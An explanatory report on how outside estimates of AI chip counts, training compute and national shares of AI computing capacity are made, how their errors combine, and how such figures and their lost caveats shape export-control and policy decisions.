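# How uncertain outside estimates of AI compute and capabilities reach government decisions

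## Who produces the numbers and which decisions use them

Governments restrict the export of AI chips, place legal duties on the developers of large AI models, and pay for their own computing capacity. To do this well, they need to know how many chips exist, where the chips are, how much computing went into a given model, and what that model can do. Official statistics cover almost none of this, so officials rely on third-party estimates, which are figures produced by neither the government using them nor the company they describe. Even a careful estimate can be off by a factor of two, as its author will often acknowledge.

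### Chips, operations and equivalents

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models, mostly by doing a huge number of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own. By late 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, about half of them Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. At full load, one chip uses roughly 1,000 watts, the same as a kitchen microwave, but runs for much longer at a time.

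A FLOP, the unit of computing work, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total FLOP its developer used to train it. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a single chip would need about 16,000 years at that speed.

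A chip's top speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise, but halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. The US government's export-control score, total processing performance (TPP), accounts for this by multiplying peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (990 × 16). At 8 bits, the chip runs twice as fast, so its score is the same.

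Researchers who want to add up different chips usually convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the H100's speed counts as two. This is convenient but loses information. For example, Nvidia's newer H200 counts as one H100 on peak speed because its arithmetic speed is the same, even though its faster memory helps a good deal when running large models.

### The decisions

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why policymakers turned to compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects, so a government can detect large collections of them and keep them from particular buyers, and only a few companies can make them. The paper also argues that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". That is true for whoever runs the machines, but an outsider has to get the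 number from the operator or estimate it. The paper describes four ways to gain visibility into AI development. The first is to estimate an actor's AI capabilities from public information about its compute. The other three are compulsory reporting, an international chip registry and workload monitoring, which all need new rules or the companies' cooperation. Estimation needs neither, which partly explains why there is so much of it.

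Export rules are the most direct use of these estimates. In its 2026 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, moved sales of the H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Anyone with a data sheet can check those two limits. Exports to China must also not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers, which is harder to check because it requires an estimate of world supply. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* offers figures for this purpose.

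Several laws impose duties on the developer of any model whose training compute exceeds a set threshold, so the people drafting such a law have to guess how many models it will cover. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend gave an estimate of around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

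A government that sets an investment target as a share of the world's AI computing capacity must know the total, which no official body publishes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large clusters (groups of chips wired together to work as one system), finds that Britain, Germany and Japan now play marginal roles despite their strength in traditional supercomputing. A ministry could quote that finding directly in a budget request.

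The last use is assessing rivals, which in practice mostly means American assessments of China. These draw on estimates of chips, clusters and smuggling, and on scores for what each country's models can do. The same number often serves several purposes. For example, an estimate of China's compute bears on whether export controls are working, how much the US should build and how far behind Chinese developers are.

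### Why governments lack figures of their own

Governments do collect some data through their own procedures. US export regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require companies applying to export AI hardware to state the total TPP of each item, added up chip by chip. Such administrative data can be very good, but licence applications cover only the exports that companies ask permission for. They leave out smuggled chips and the chips that Chinese companies make at home.

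AI developers are disclosing less about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. It is the latest edition of an annual scorecard by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41, and training compute was among the most opaque topics. Nine of the indicators concern compute, including the amount used in the final training run, the total including experiments, the type and number of chips, the energy consumed, and how the company divides its compute among its teams.

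Some of that 17-point fall comes from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. Four companies also entered the index for the first time, all with below-average scores. For both reasons, the averages are not directly comparable. Other evidence also suggests that companies are disclosing less. The share that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others scored nothing on basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The clearest example, though a small one, is the Israeli company AI21 Labs, which disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP but gave no figure in 2025,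 when it was still one of the three top scorers.

A legal duty does not guarantee disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found no such summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although several small open-source teams had published them. The duty covers data, not compute, but these are the same companies whose compute outsiders try to estimate.

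Chip makers publish audited accounts, but these don't reliably show where the chips end up. Nvidia took in $81.6 billion in the quarter to 26 April 2026. It assigns revenue to the place where its direct customer has its headquarters, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. Many direct customers are distributors or companies that assemble servers. If a Taiwanese assembler buys the chips, the sale counts as Taiwanese whether the servers end up in Texas or Malaysia. Nvidia estimates its revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. The filing is more definite about China, where Nvidia shipped no Hopper-generation data-centre chips that quarter, compared with $4.6 billion worth a year earlier. Researchers have begun to use trade records to locate chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a database,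 updated in November 2026, that uses customs data to estimate where they went.

There is even less public data on China. When Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted AI computing capacity by country, they took the data from Epoch AI, a nonprofit, even though the US central bank has a large research staff of its own. They labelled the Chinese figures lower bounds, citing limited coverage and the opacity of China's computing infrastructure, and left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

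*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments develop confidential reporting systems covering, among other things, how AI companies distribute their compute, and that third parties estimate the same distribution from public sources. So far, third parties have made much more progress than governments.

### Who makes the estimates, and who pays them

The most important producers of these estimates are two nonprofit research institutes, Epoch AI and METR. Epoch AI, founded in 2021, publishes free databases of more than 3,200 AI models and more than 500 clusters, along with data on chip sales and data centres. It takes donations and also sells commissioned research and expert briefings. METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. It is funded by donations, and AI companies have given it free access to their models.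 Institutes like these need to show funders that people use their work. The *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes Epoch AI's short "Data Insights" as citable sources, each built around one graph and one takeaway. That format gets the numbers read, but it probably also makes it easier for readers to come away with the headline figure and not the uncertainty range.

Think tanks turn estimates into recommendations and sometimes produce their own. RAND earns most of its income from US government contracts. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is funded by foundations, companies and governments, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) by dues, gifts and its endowment, and the Institute for Progress by philanthropic grants. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a foundation that treats risks from advanced AI as a priority. It has funded CNAS, RAND, the Institute for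 Progress and Epoch AI. Organisations that agree with each other may therefore share a funder and a set of concerns, although that doesn't make their numbers wrong.

Paid analysts sell to people with money at stake. SemiAnalysis offers subscriptions and consulting on the chip industry, TechInsights takes chips apart and sells its findings, and IDC sells market research. Investment banks write for clients who trade shares in the companies the banks cover, and may do other business with those companies. These analysts often have the best industry contacts, and their clients will notice if a bad forecast loses them money. But much of their method is behind a paywall or relies on sources that nobody else can question.

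Chip makers are also a source, and they know their own sales better than anyone and have the most to gain or lose. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 on unsold stock and purchase commitments for the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. When it filed its accounts for the quarter to April 2026, it had not yet earned anything from its new H200 licences. Chip makers also argue collectively through their American trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) responded to a rule that would have capped AI chip exports to many countries. Officials have to listen to these companies because of what they know, but also have to discount what they hear because the companies have a stake in the outcome.

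These suppliers draw on one another's figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and the media as its sources. Epoch AI's figures on who owns the world's chips build on that sales data and on additional analyst estimates. Other publications then repeat the results. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, a yearly compendium, promises policymakers "unbiased, rigorously vetted, broadly sourced data", and its editions cite Epoch AI. An official who finds the same figure in three publications may therefore be seeing a single estimate repeated.

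### Five sources of error

*Incomplete coverage* means that a dataset contains only some of the chips, clusters or models that exist. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only chips from five designers, so its total omits all others. For models well below the frontier, such as those around 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI warns that the number of models published could easily be four times its projections. A gap like this does limited harm if its size is known, but much more if someone compares two countries and the dataset covers one far better than the other.

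*Unclear units* arise when people use one word for different quantities. For example, some companies advertise "sparse" chip speeds, which a chip reaches only by skipping part of the arithmetic, while others quote "dense" speeds. On Nvidia's chips, the sparse number is typically double the dense one. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) explains the difference and says the company usually quotes dense speeds. A similar problem arises when compute is counted by owner in one place and by user in another. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. But developers rent much of the compute they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out, and a table of owners would count rented chips under the cloud companies.

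An estimate has *uncertain model inputs* when someone had to guess a number that goes into the calculation, even if the calculation itself is sound. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts Google DeepMind at about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google splits its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products. A 90% range mostly captures this kind of error. The estimator believes the range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, but it reflects only the doubts the estimator thought to include, so it does not account for a cluster that nobody has heard of.

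*Forecasting error* comes from extending a trend, and it grows with the length of the forecast. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. Over three years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by 64 and sixfold growth by 216, so uncertainty about the growth rate alone makes the high forecast more than three times the low one. The trend may also stop, which would put compute below both forecasts.

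*Deliberate concealment* happens when people want the number to be wrong or unavailable. As with incomplete coverage, only part of the total is visible, but scaling up from that part is much riskier because the people hiding the chips choose what stays visible. Smuggling is the clearest example. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. Boasting brokers and exaggerated accusations can also push a figure up, so Epoch AI adjusts its database of smuggling allegations down for false or overstated claims and up for shipments that reporters and enforcement agencies missed.

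## How outsiders estimate compute and how large the errors are

Most published figures for AI compute come from multiplying or dividing a few inputs. Outsiders can usually look up all but one or two of these, and most of the error comes from the ones they have to guess.

### The training compute of one model

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, the estimate is simple:

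training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it reads. Processing each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, or another 4 FLOP per parameter. Epoch AI's 2022 guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, derives this two-to-one ratio and warns that the resulting formula, about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, is a rule of thumb.

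The rule overestimates the compute used to train the Transformer, the 2017 Google model whose design most language models now share. The model had 213 million parameters and trained on about 7.5 billion tokens, so the rule gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18. Nearly all of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters in a lookup table for words, which involves no multiplication. Such tables hold a far smaller share of the parameters in today's much larger models.

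Estimates can be much further off for the many recent models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation gives a figure 18 times too high.

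Developers of closed models such as GPT-4 publish neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens. The token count is usually harder to guess, because a model's price and speed give some indication of its size but not of how long it was trained.

The other main method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Developers rarely report it, so outsiders usually guess it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts the typical range for large training runs at 30% to 50%. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. At 30%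 utilisation it would be 4.7 × 10^25, and at 50% it would be 7.8 × 10^25.

The peak speed can cause larger errors than utilisation, because it depends on how many bits the developer used for each number. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single chip. Its developers did not report the number format, which leaves the compute uncertain by a factor of four. For DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main phase of training, on Nvidia H800s, which have the same peak speed as the H100. Given the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP above, utilisation was about 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, and utilisation was only 17% of that peak. An outsider who knew about the 8-bit arithmetic and assumed the usual 40% would have overestimated the compute by a factor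 of 2.3.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because that avoids guessing the utilisation. Its 2022 guide recommends using both methods and comparing the results. For the few models where this was possible, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. But those models were unusually well documented, so the agreement is only weak evidence about closed models.

When a developer discloses almost nothing, estimators can work backwards from test scores. For each benchmark, they plot the scores of models with known training compute against that compute, fit an S-shaped curve, and read off the compute that matches the developer's score. Ideally, they average the results over many benchmarks. This method assumes that the developer was about as efficient as the developers of the comparison models. For leading models from 2024, Epoch AI used only comparison models that were at least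 about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. If a developer has found a better training method, its model scores higher for the same compute, and the estimate will be too high. Epoch AI also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

Researchers estimating carbon emissions face the same lack of disclosure. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimated the emissions from training 5,227 popular open models. It sorted the models by how much their developers disclosed and used patterns among the well-documented ones to estimate the rest. The total was about 60,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, plus or minus 24,000. As with benchmark scores, the method assumes that developers who disclose little resemble those who disclose a lot.

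### Counting chips

For companies that sell chips, the usual starting point is their accounts:

chips sold = revenue ÷ average price

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales divides that revenue among Nvidia's chip models, using what executives say on earnings calls, and then divides each share by an estimated price. The price is the main guess, because large customers negotiate their own. In 2024, analysts' and press estimates for one H100 ranged from about $20,000 to $40,000. At those prices, $10 billion of revenue could mean 250,000 to 500,000 chips. Nvidia also sells some chips inside servers, so part of the revenue is for other components.

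Estimates for other companies require more guesses. AMD reports revenue from AI chips together with revenue from ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI has to estimate the AI chips' share, which it puts at between 25% and 40% of AMD's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2025. Google buys its AI chips, called TPUs, from the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue and works out a price per chip from the manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. A chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at a 50% margin and $2,500 at a 60% margin, so assuming 50% when the true margin is 60% would overstate the chip count by a quarter.

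Analysts can also start from the factory:

chips made = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

A chip factory prints many copies of a chip design on a wafer, a round slice of silicon, and then cuts the wafer into dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 80 dies on each, and each finished chip contains two dies. The factory would make 120,000 chips at a 30% yield, 200,000 at 50%, and 280,000 at 70%. Outsiders usually have to guess the yield because factories treat it as a trade secret. This is one reason estimates of Huawei's output differ so widely.

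The two formulas also count different things, since a factory may make a die months before the finished chip sells. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components therefore adjusts for manufacturing delays and for chips that Nvidia and AMD hold in stock when it converts chip sales into the wafers and memory they required.

When an AI developer rents its chips, outsiders can also estimate its compute from its electricity use. OpenAI disclosed that it was using about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that an H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 chips draw about 2,090 watts each but have the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so if OpenAI used only GB200s, it would have 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips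 follows Nvidia's sales and estimates 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million, close to the figure from the power method. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gives a figure about 30% higher than the power method does.

Anthropic's figure rests on weaker evidence. It starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a number from a memo about Anthropic that OpenAI sent to its own investors. Epoch AI widens the range to between 1.0 and 1.9 gigawatts to allow for possible bias. It also notes that Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, whereas the memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much capacity. Anthropic has since filed to go public, which forced it to disclose much more. But the filing gives neither the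 power capacity nor the split between types of chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so outsiders still have to estimate both.

### How errors combine

Errors are easiest to express as factors because these formulas multiply and divide. If an estimator knows a number to within a factor of 1.4, the true value probably lies between the estimate divided by 1.4 and the estimate multiplied by 1.4.

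Take the training run with 20,000 chips again. Suppose the estimator knows the number of chips and the training time each to a factor of 1.4, and the utilisation to a factor of 1.3. If the three errors are independent, they combine like this:

ln(total factor) = √[(ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.3)²] = √(0.113 + 0.113 + 0.069) ≈ 0.54

The total factor is e^0.54, or about 1.7, which gives a range from 3.6 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Multiplying the three factors would give 2.5, which is too large if the errors are independent, because all three are unlikely to be far too high or far too low at once. The largest errors account for most of the total. Even if the estimator learned the utilisation exactly, the total factor would fall only from 1.7 to 1.6.

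This assumes the errors are independent, and often they aren't. If the chip count and the training time both come from one anonymous source who likes to exaggerate, both are probably too high, and neither error offsets the other. In the extreme case where all three errors move together, the factors multiply to 2.5, and the range widens to between 2.4 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors, the combined factor is about 2.1. An estimator who assumes independence when the inputs share a source will publish a range that is too narrow, even if the range for each input was right.

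Estimates in this field often share sources. Epoch AI inferred the hardware and training time for GPT-4 from secondhand reporting. The H100 prices it collected include several from SemiAnalysis and one from the *Financial Times*, which was quoting SemiAnalysis.

The same applies when an estimator adds up figures. Suppose four quarterly sales figures are equal and each is uncertain by 30%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the annual total is uncertain by only 15%. If the errors all come from the same wrong price, they don't cancel and the total is uncertain by 30%.

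Careful estimators model some of the correlation between errors in their inputs. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024 partly from its cloud spending in 2024 and 2025. Both spending figures come from the same news outlet, *The Information*, and Epoch AI assumes their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Such calculations usually use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws each input at random from its range thousands of times and records the spread of the results. The simulation includes only the correlations that the estimator specifies.

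Dependence between inputs can also reduce the error in an estimate. In the formula that Wang and colleagues use for carbon emissions, lower utilisation means each chip draws less power but training takes longer. These two effects cancel, so once the training compute is known, an error in the assumed utilisation doesn't change the emissions estimate.

### The ranges that Epoch AI publishes

Epoch AI gives each model in its database one of three confidence labels, each of which stands for a 90% range.

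| Label | Error factor in either direction | Top of the range ÷ bottom | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | about 10 | The developer reported the figure, or only the utilisation is missing |
| Likely | 10 | 100 | MedBERT, with its unreported number format |
| Speculative | about 31 | about 1,000 | GPT-4, known from secondhand reports |

These ranges are much wider than most readers would expect from a point on a graph. If a model has a Speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. That range spans more than one legal threshold, so it is unclear which ones the model exceeds. Epoch AI marks Speculative models on its graph with a small question mark, but anyone who copies the number into a report has to add the warning separately.

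The labels are also coarse, so a figure that the developer reported directly gets the same label as one that could be off by a factor of two. Each label covers the model's parameter count and training data size as well as its compute, and reflects whichever is least certain. A model with well-documented compute can therefore get a poor label because nobody knows how much data it used. The labels are more useful for deciding which estimates to leave out of an analysis than for judging whether a model is just above or below a threshold.

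The ranges for chip sales are much narrower, because company accounts show the revenue. Most extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI, and some are narrower still. For Nvidia's A100 in the third quarter of 2022, the data behind Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* give 215,200 chips, with a range from 165,507 to 279,450, or a factor of 1.3 either way. Epoch AI leaves the figures unrounded because this makes totals slightly more accurate, and it asks readers not to treat them as precise.

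### What later disclosures revealed

The best way to test a published range is to compare it with the true number if the company later reveals it. Chip makers have revealed such numbers at least twice.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) and 6 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. He was counting Blackwell dies, and each chip contains two, so the comparable number is 3 million. Anyone who missed this would have doubled the Blackwell total. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% above Huang's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% below his adjusted figure.

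These are good results, but the Hopper comparison is not a fully independent test. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 its researchers found a bug that had made their code use higher prices than intended. When they fixed it, the estimated number of Hopper chips rose above Nvidia's figure, so they raised their price assumptions and ended up almost where they had started. Using the new information this way was sensible, but it means the model now matches Nvidia's Hopper figure partly because Epoch AI adjusted it to.

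In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips. On 5 February, Amazon put the number at just over 1.4 million, so the estimate had been too high by a factor of about 1.8. Epoch AI had good evidence from satellite images and company statements about two large sites, which together held about a million of the chips. But to estimate the worldwide total, it had to guess what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 capacity was at those sites and what share of Amazon's total Trainium2 capacity Anthropic used. Epoch AI's current version of this calculation gives 1.9 million, with a range from 1.3 million to 2.7 million, so the true figure is near the bottom of the range.

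A Morgan Stanley forecast from a year earlier was more accurate. It used the factory capacity that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had set aside for Amazon to predict 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for 2025. Adding the roughly 300,000 that Epoch AI now assigns to 2024 gives a total that matches Amazon's figure. This shows the value of trying a method with different inputs, though one success doesn't show that estimating from factory capacity is better in general.

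The error was in Epoch AI's estimate for Trainium, which it had named as the chip estimate it was least confident in; it was most confident in the one for Nvidia. Epoch AI did not change its Trainium2 figure until 23 March, more than six weeks after Amazon's announcement, and anyone who had already copied the old figure into a briefing would have had to go back and check.

Estimates can also change a lot without any disclosure. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its TPU model after experts told it that Google switches to new chip generations faster than Epoch AI had assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of chips by only 5% but their total computing power by 36%. The mix of chips still matters a lot. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments grew by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while the computing power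 they delivered doubled.

Both disclosures came from American companies that had shareholders to inform and achievements to publicize. They don't reveal much about the training compute of closed models, for which the published ranges are widest, or about Chinese chip makers that disclose little.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Even an accurate number can mislead if readers misunderstand what it covers. DeepSeek's technical report for V3 said that the full training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The figure is plausible, since the chip-hours fit the model's size and training data at a normal level of utilisation. The report explicitly said that the cost excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips.

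When DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025, few people noticed the caveat, and many took $5.6 million to be the cost of catching up with the leading American companies. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion of its market value, as investors worried that AI developers would need far fewer chips. The same day, President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry and welcomed the idea that companies could get the same results without spending billions. But Howard Lutnick, his nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that week that DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia chips and found ways around export controls.

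The mistake was to compare the cost of one training run with everything American companies spent on AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a fairer comparison when he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. On that basis, DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper, which is impressive but far smaller than the gap between millions and billions. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost well over $1 billion. That estimate is much less certain than the $5.6 million figure for the training run, but more relevant to how much hardware a company needs to compete.

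The same gap exists in the standard data on training compute. In its 2022 guide, Epoch AI recommends leaving out the trial runs used to settle on a design, partly because developers seldom report them. This makes models easier to compare but omits a large part of the compute needed to build one. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which Tom's Hardware estimates at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of that went to final training runs, so even with audited accounts, an outsider can't work out the American equivalent of DeepSeek's $5.6 million.

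## National shares of AI compute drawn from partial samples

Nobody has counted the world's total AI compute, so a country's share of it can only be estimated. The best-known shares, about 75% for the United States and 15% for China, come from a dataset that covers only 10% to 20% of world capacity. Politicians and campaigners have since quoted them as shares of the world total.

### Building the dataset

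Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues built their own dataset for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published in April 2025, because the existing sources did not suit them. The Top500 list of supercomputers relies on voluntary submissions, and China stopped submitting in 2022. Commercial databases were closed to the public.

The researchers ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day steps, and got more than 20,000 pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the name and chip count of any cluster on each page. After removing duplicates, the team had about 2,500 candidates, which they checked by hand. They also added clusters from existing lists, including the Top500. When owners gave only a vague figure, as Amazon did in advertising clusters of "more than 4,000" chips, the team had to guess the number.

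Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for clusters in China and Hong Kong. The team has not published their method, because some Chinese websites cited in earlier reports later lost content or started serving malware. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), the public version of the dataset hides the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their specifications to one significant figure. This protects the sources but stops most readers from checking the Chinese entries.

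A cluster qualified if it was on one campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the largest cluster known at the time. Of 825 entries, the team excluded 355, mostly because they were too small, still being planned, possible duplicates or spread over several sites. The team calculated the national shares from the other 470. In March 2025, the working clusters in the sample totaled 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union.

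American capacity is nearly eight times China's by those totals, but five times by the shares of 75% and 15%. The ratios differ because the shares compare speeds at 16 bits, while the H100-equivalents compare each chip's speed in the lowest-precision format it supports with the H100's speed at 8 bits. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but has no 8-bit mode therefore counts as half an H100. Chinese clusters presumably contain more of these chips.

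### What the dataset misses

Pilz and colleagues compared their counts with public estimates of chip production and found that coverage varied widely. Their counts included 20% to 37% of all Nvidia H100s, but under 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for China, such as the H20. They included 43% of Meta's chips and none of Apple's. These percentages are also rough. The range for H100s is wide because press reports of how many Nvidia had made differed by nearly a factor of two.

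The samples have gaps partly because some companies have little reason to disclose their computing power. Nvidia sells to many customers and has reason to publicise their clusters, but Google used its TPUs in its own data centres and gained little from announcing them. Chinese companies may keep quiet to avoid the attention of American regulators.

Low coverage distorts the national shares only if it differs between countries. The missing TPUs are probably mostly in the United States and the missing H20s are mostly in China, so the two gaps bias the shares in opposite directions.

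Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution is still "broadly representative". Their main evidence for China is a comparison with an estimate of the country's total 16-bit performance by the market-research firm IDC. At the end of each year from 2020 to 2024, the dataset contained between 10% and 20% of IDC's total, about the same as its coverage of the world. Chinese announcements often give a cluster's total performance without naming its chips, so the cluster counts towards the national total but not towards any type of chip. This could explain why the dataset has only 2% of Nvidia's chips for China despite covering a larger share of the country's total performance.

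The IDC comparison is reassuring but rough. The researchers found no reliable total for any other country, so they could not test American coverage in the same way. Their coverage of China also rose from 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2024, which alone would have nearly doubled China's apparent share if coverage elsewhere stayed constant. The dataset puts China's share at about 40% at the start of 2022, but the researchers do not know whether that peak was real.

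It is easy to work out how much uneven coverage would matter:

true share = (recorded share ÷ coverage) ÷ (the sum of recorded share ÷ coverage over all countries)

Suppose the dataset contains 7.5% of capacity in China and 15% everywhere else. Dividing each recorded share by its coverage gives 75 ÷ 0.15 = 500 for the United States, 15 ÷ 0.075 = 200 for China and 10 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 67 for everyone else. These add up to 767, so the true shares would be about 65%, 26% and 9%. Coverage of 10% in China and 20% elsewhere, both within the researchers' own range, would give the same result because only the ratio between the coverage rates matters.

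| Coverage of the US and the rest of the world | Coverage of China | US share | Chinese share | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| 15% | 7.5% | 65% | 26% | 9% |
| 10% | 20% | 81% | 8% | 11% |

The bottom row uses the IDC comparison's 2024 figure for coverage of China. The United States is far ahead in every row, so it is safe to say that it hosts most of the world's AI compute. China's share is much less certain, ranging from 8% to 26%. An official estimating how much a large shipment of chips would add to China's capacity needs a narrower range.

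A single cluster can also shift the national shares. Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, accounts for about a sixth of the sample's total performance. Without it, the American share would fall to 70% and the Chinese share would rise to 18%.

### How the caveat disappeared

The caveat about partial coverage first became less prominent in the researchers' own writing. The abstract of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives the 75% as a share of performance "in our dataset". In the executive summary, a heading puts 75% of AI supercomputers in the United States, and the dataset's coverage appears in a note to the chart. Epoch AI opened its short summary of the finding, published in June 2025, by stating that the United States contains about three-quarters of "global GPU cluster performance".

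John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), cited that summary in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 December 2025. He questioned the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China and wrote that the United States "has accumulated roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing power". He did not mention the dataset's coverage or age.

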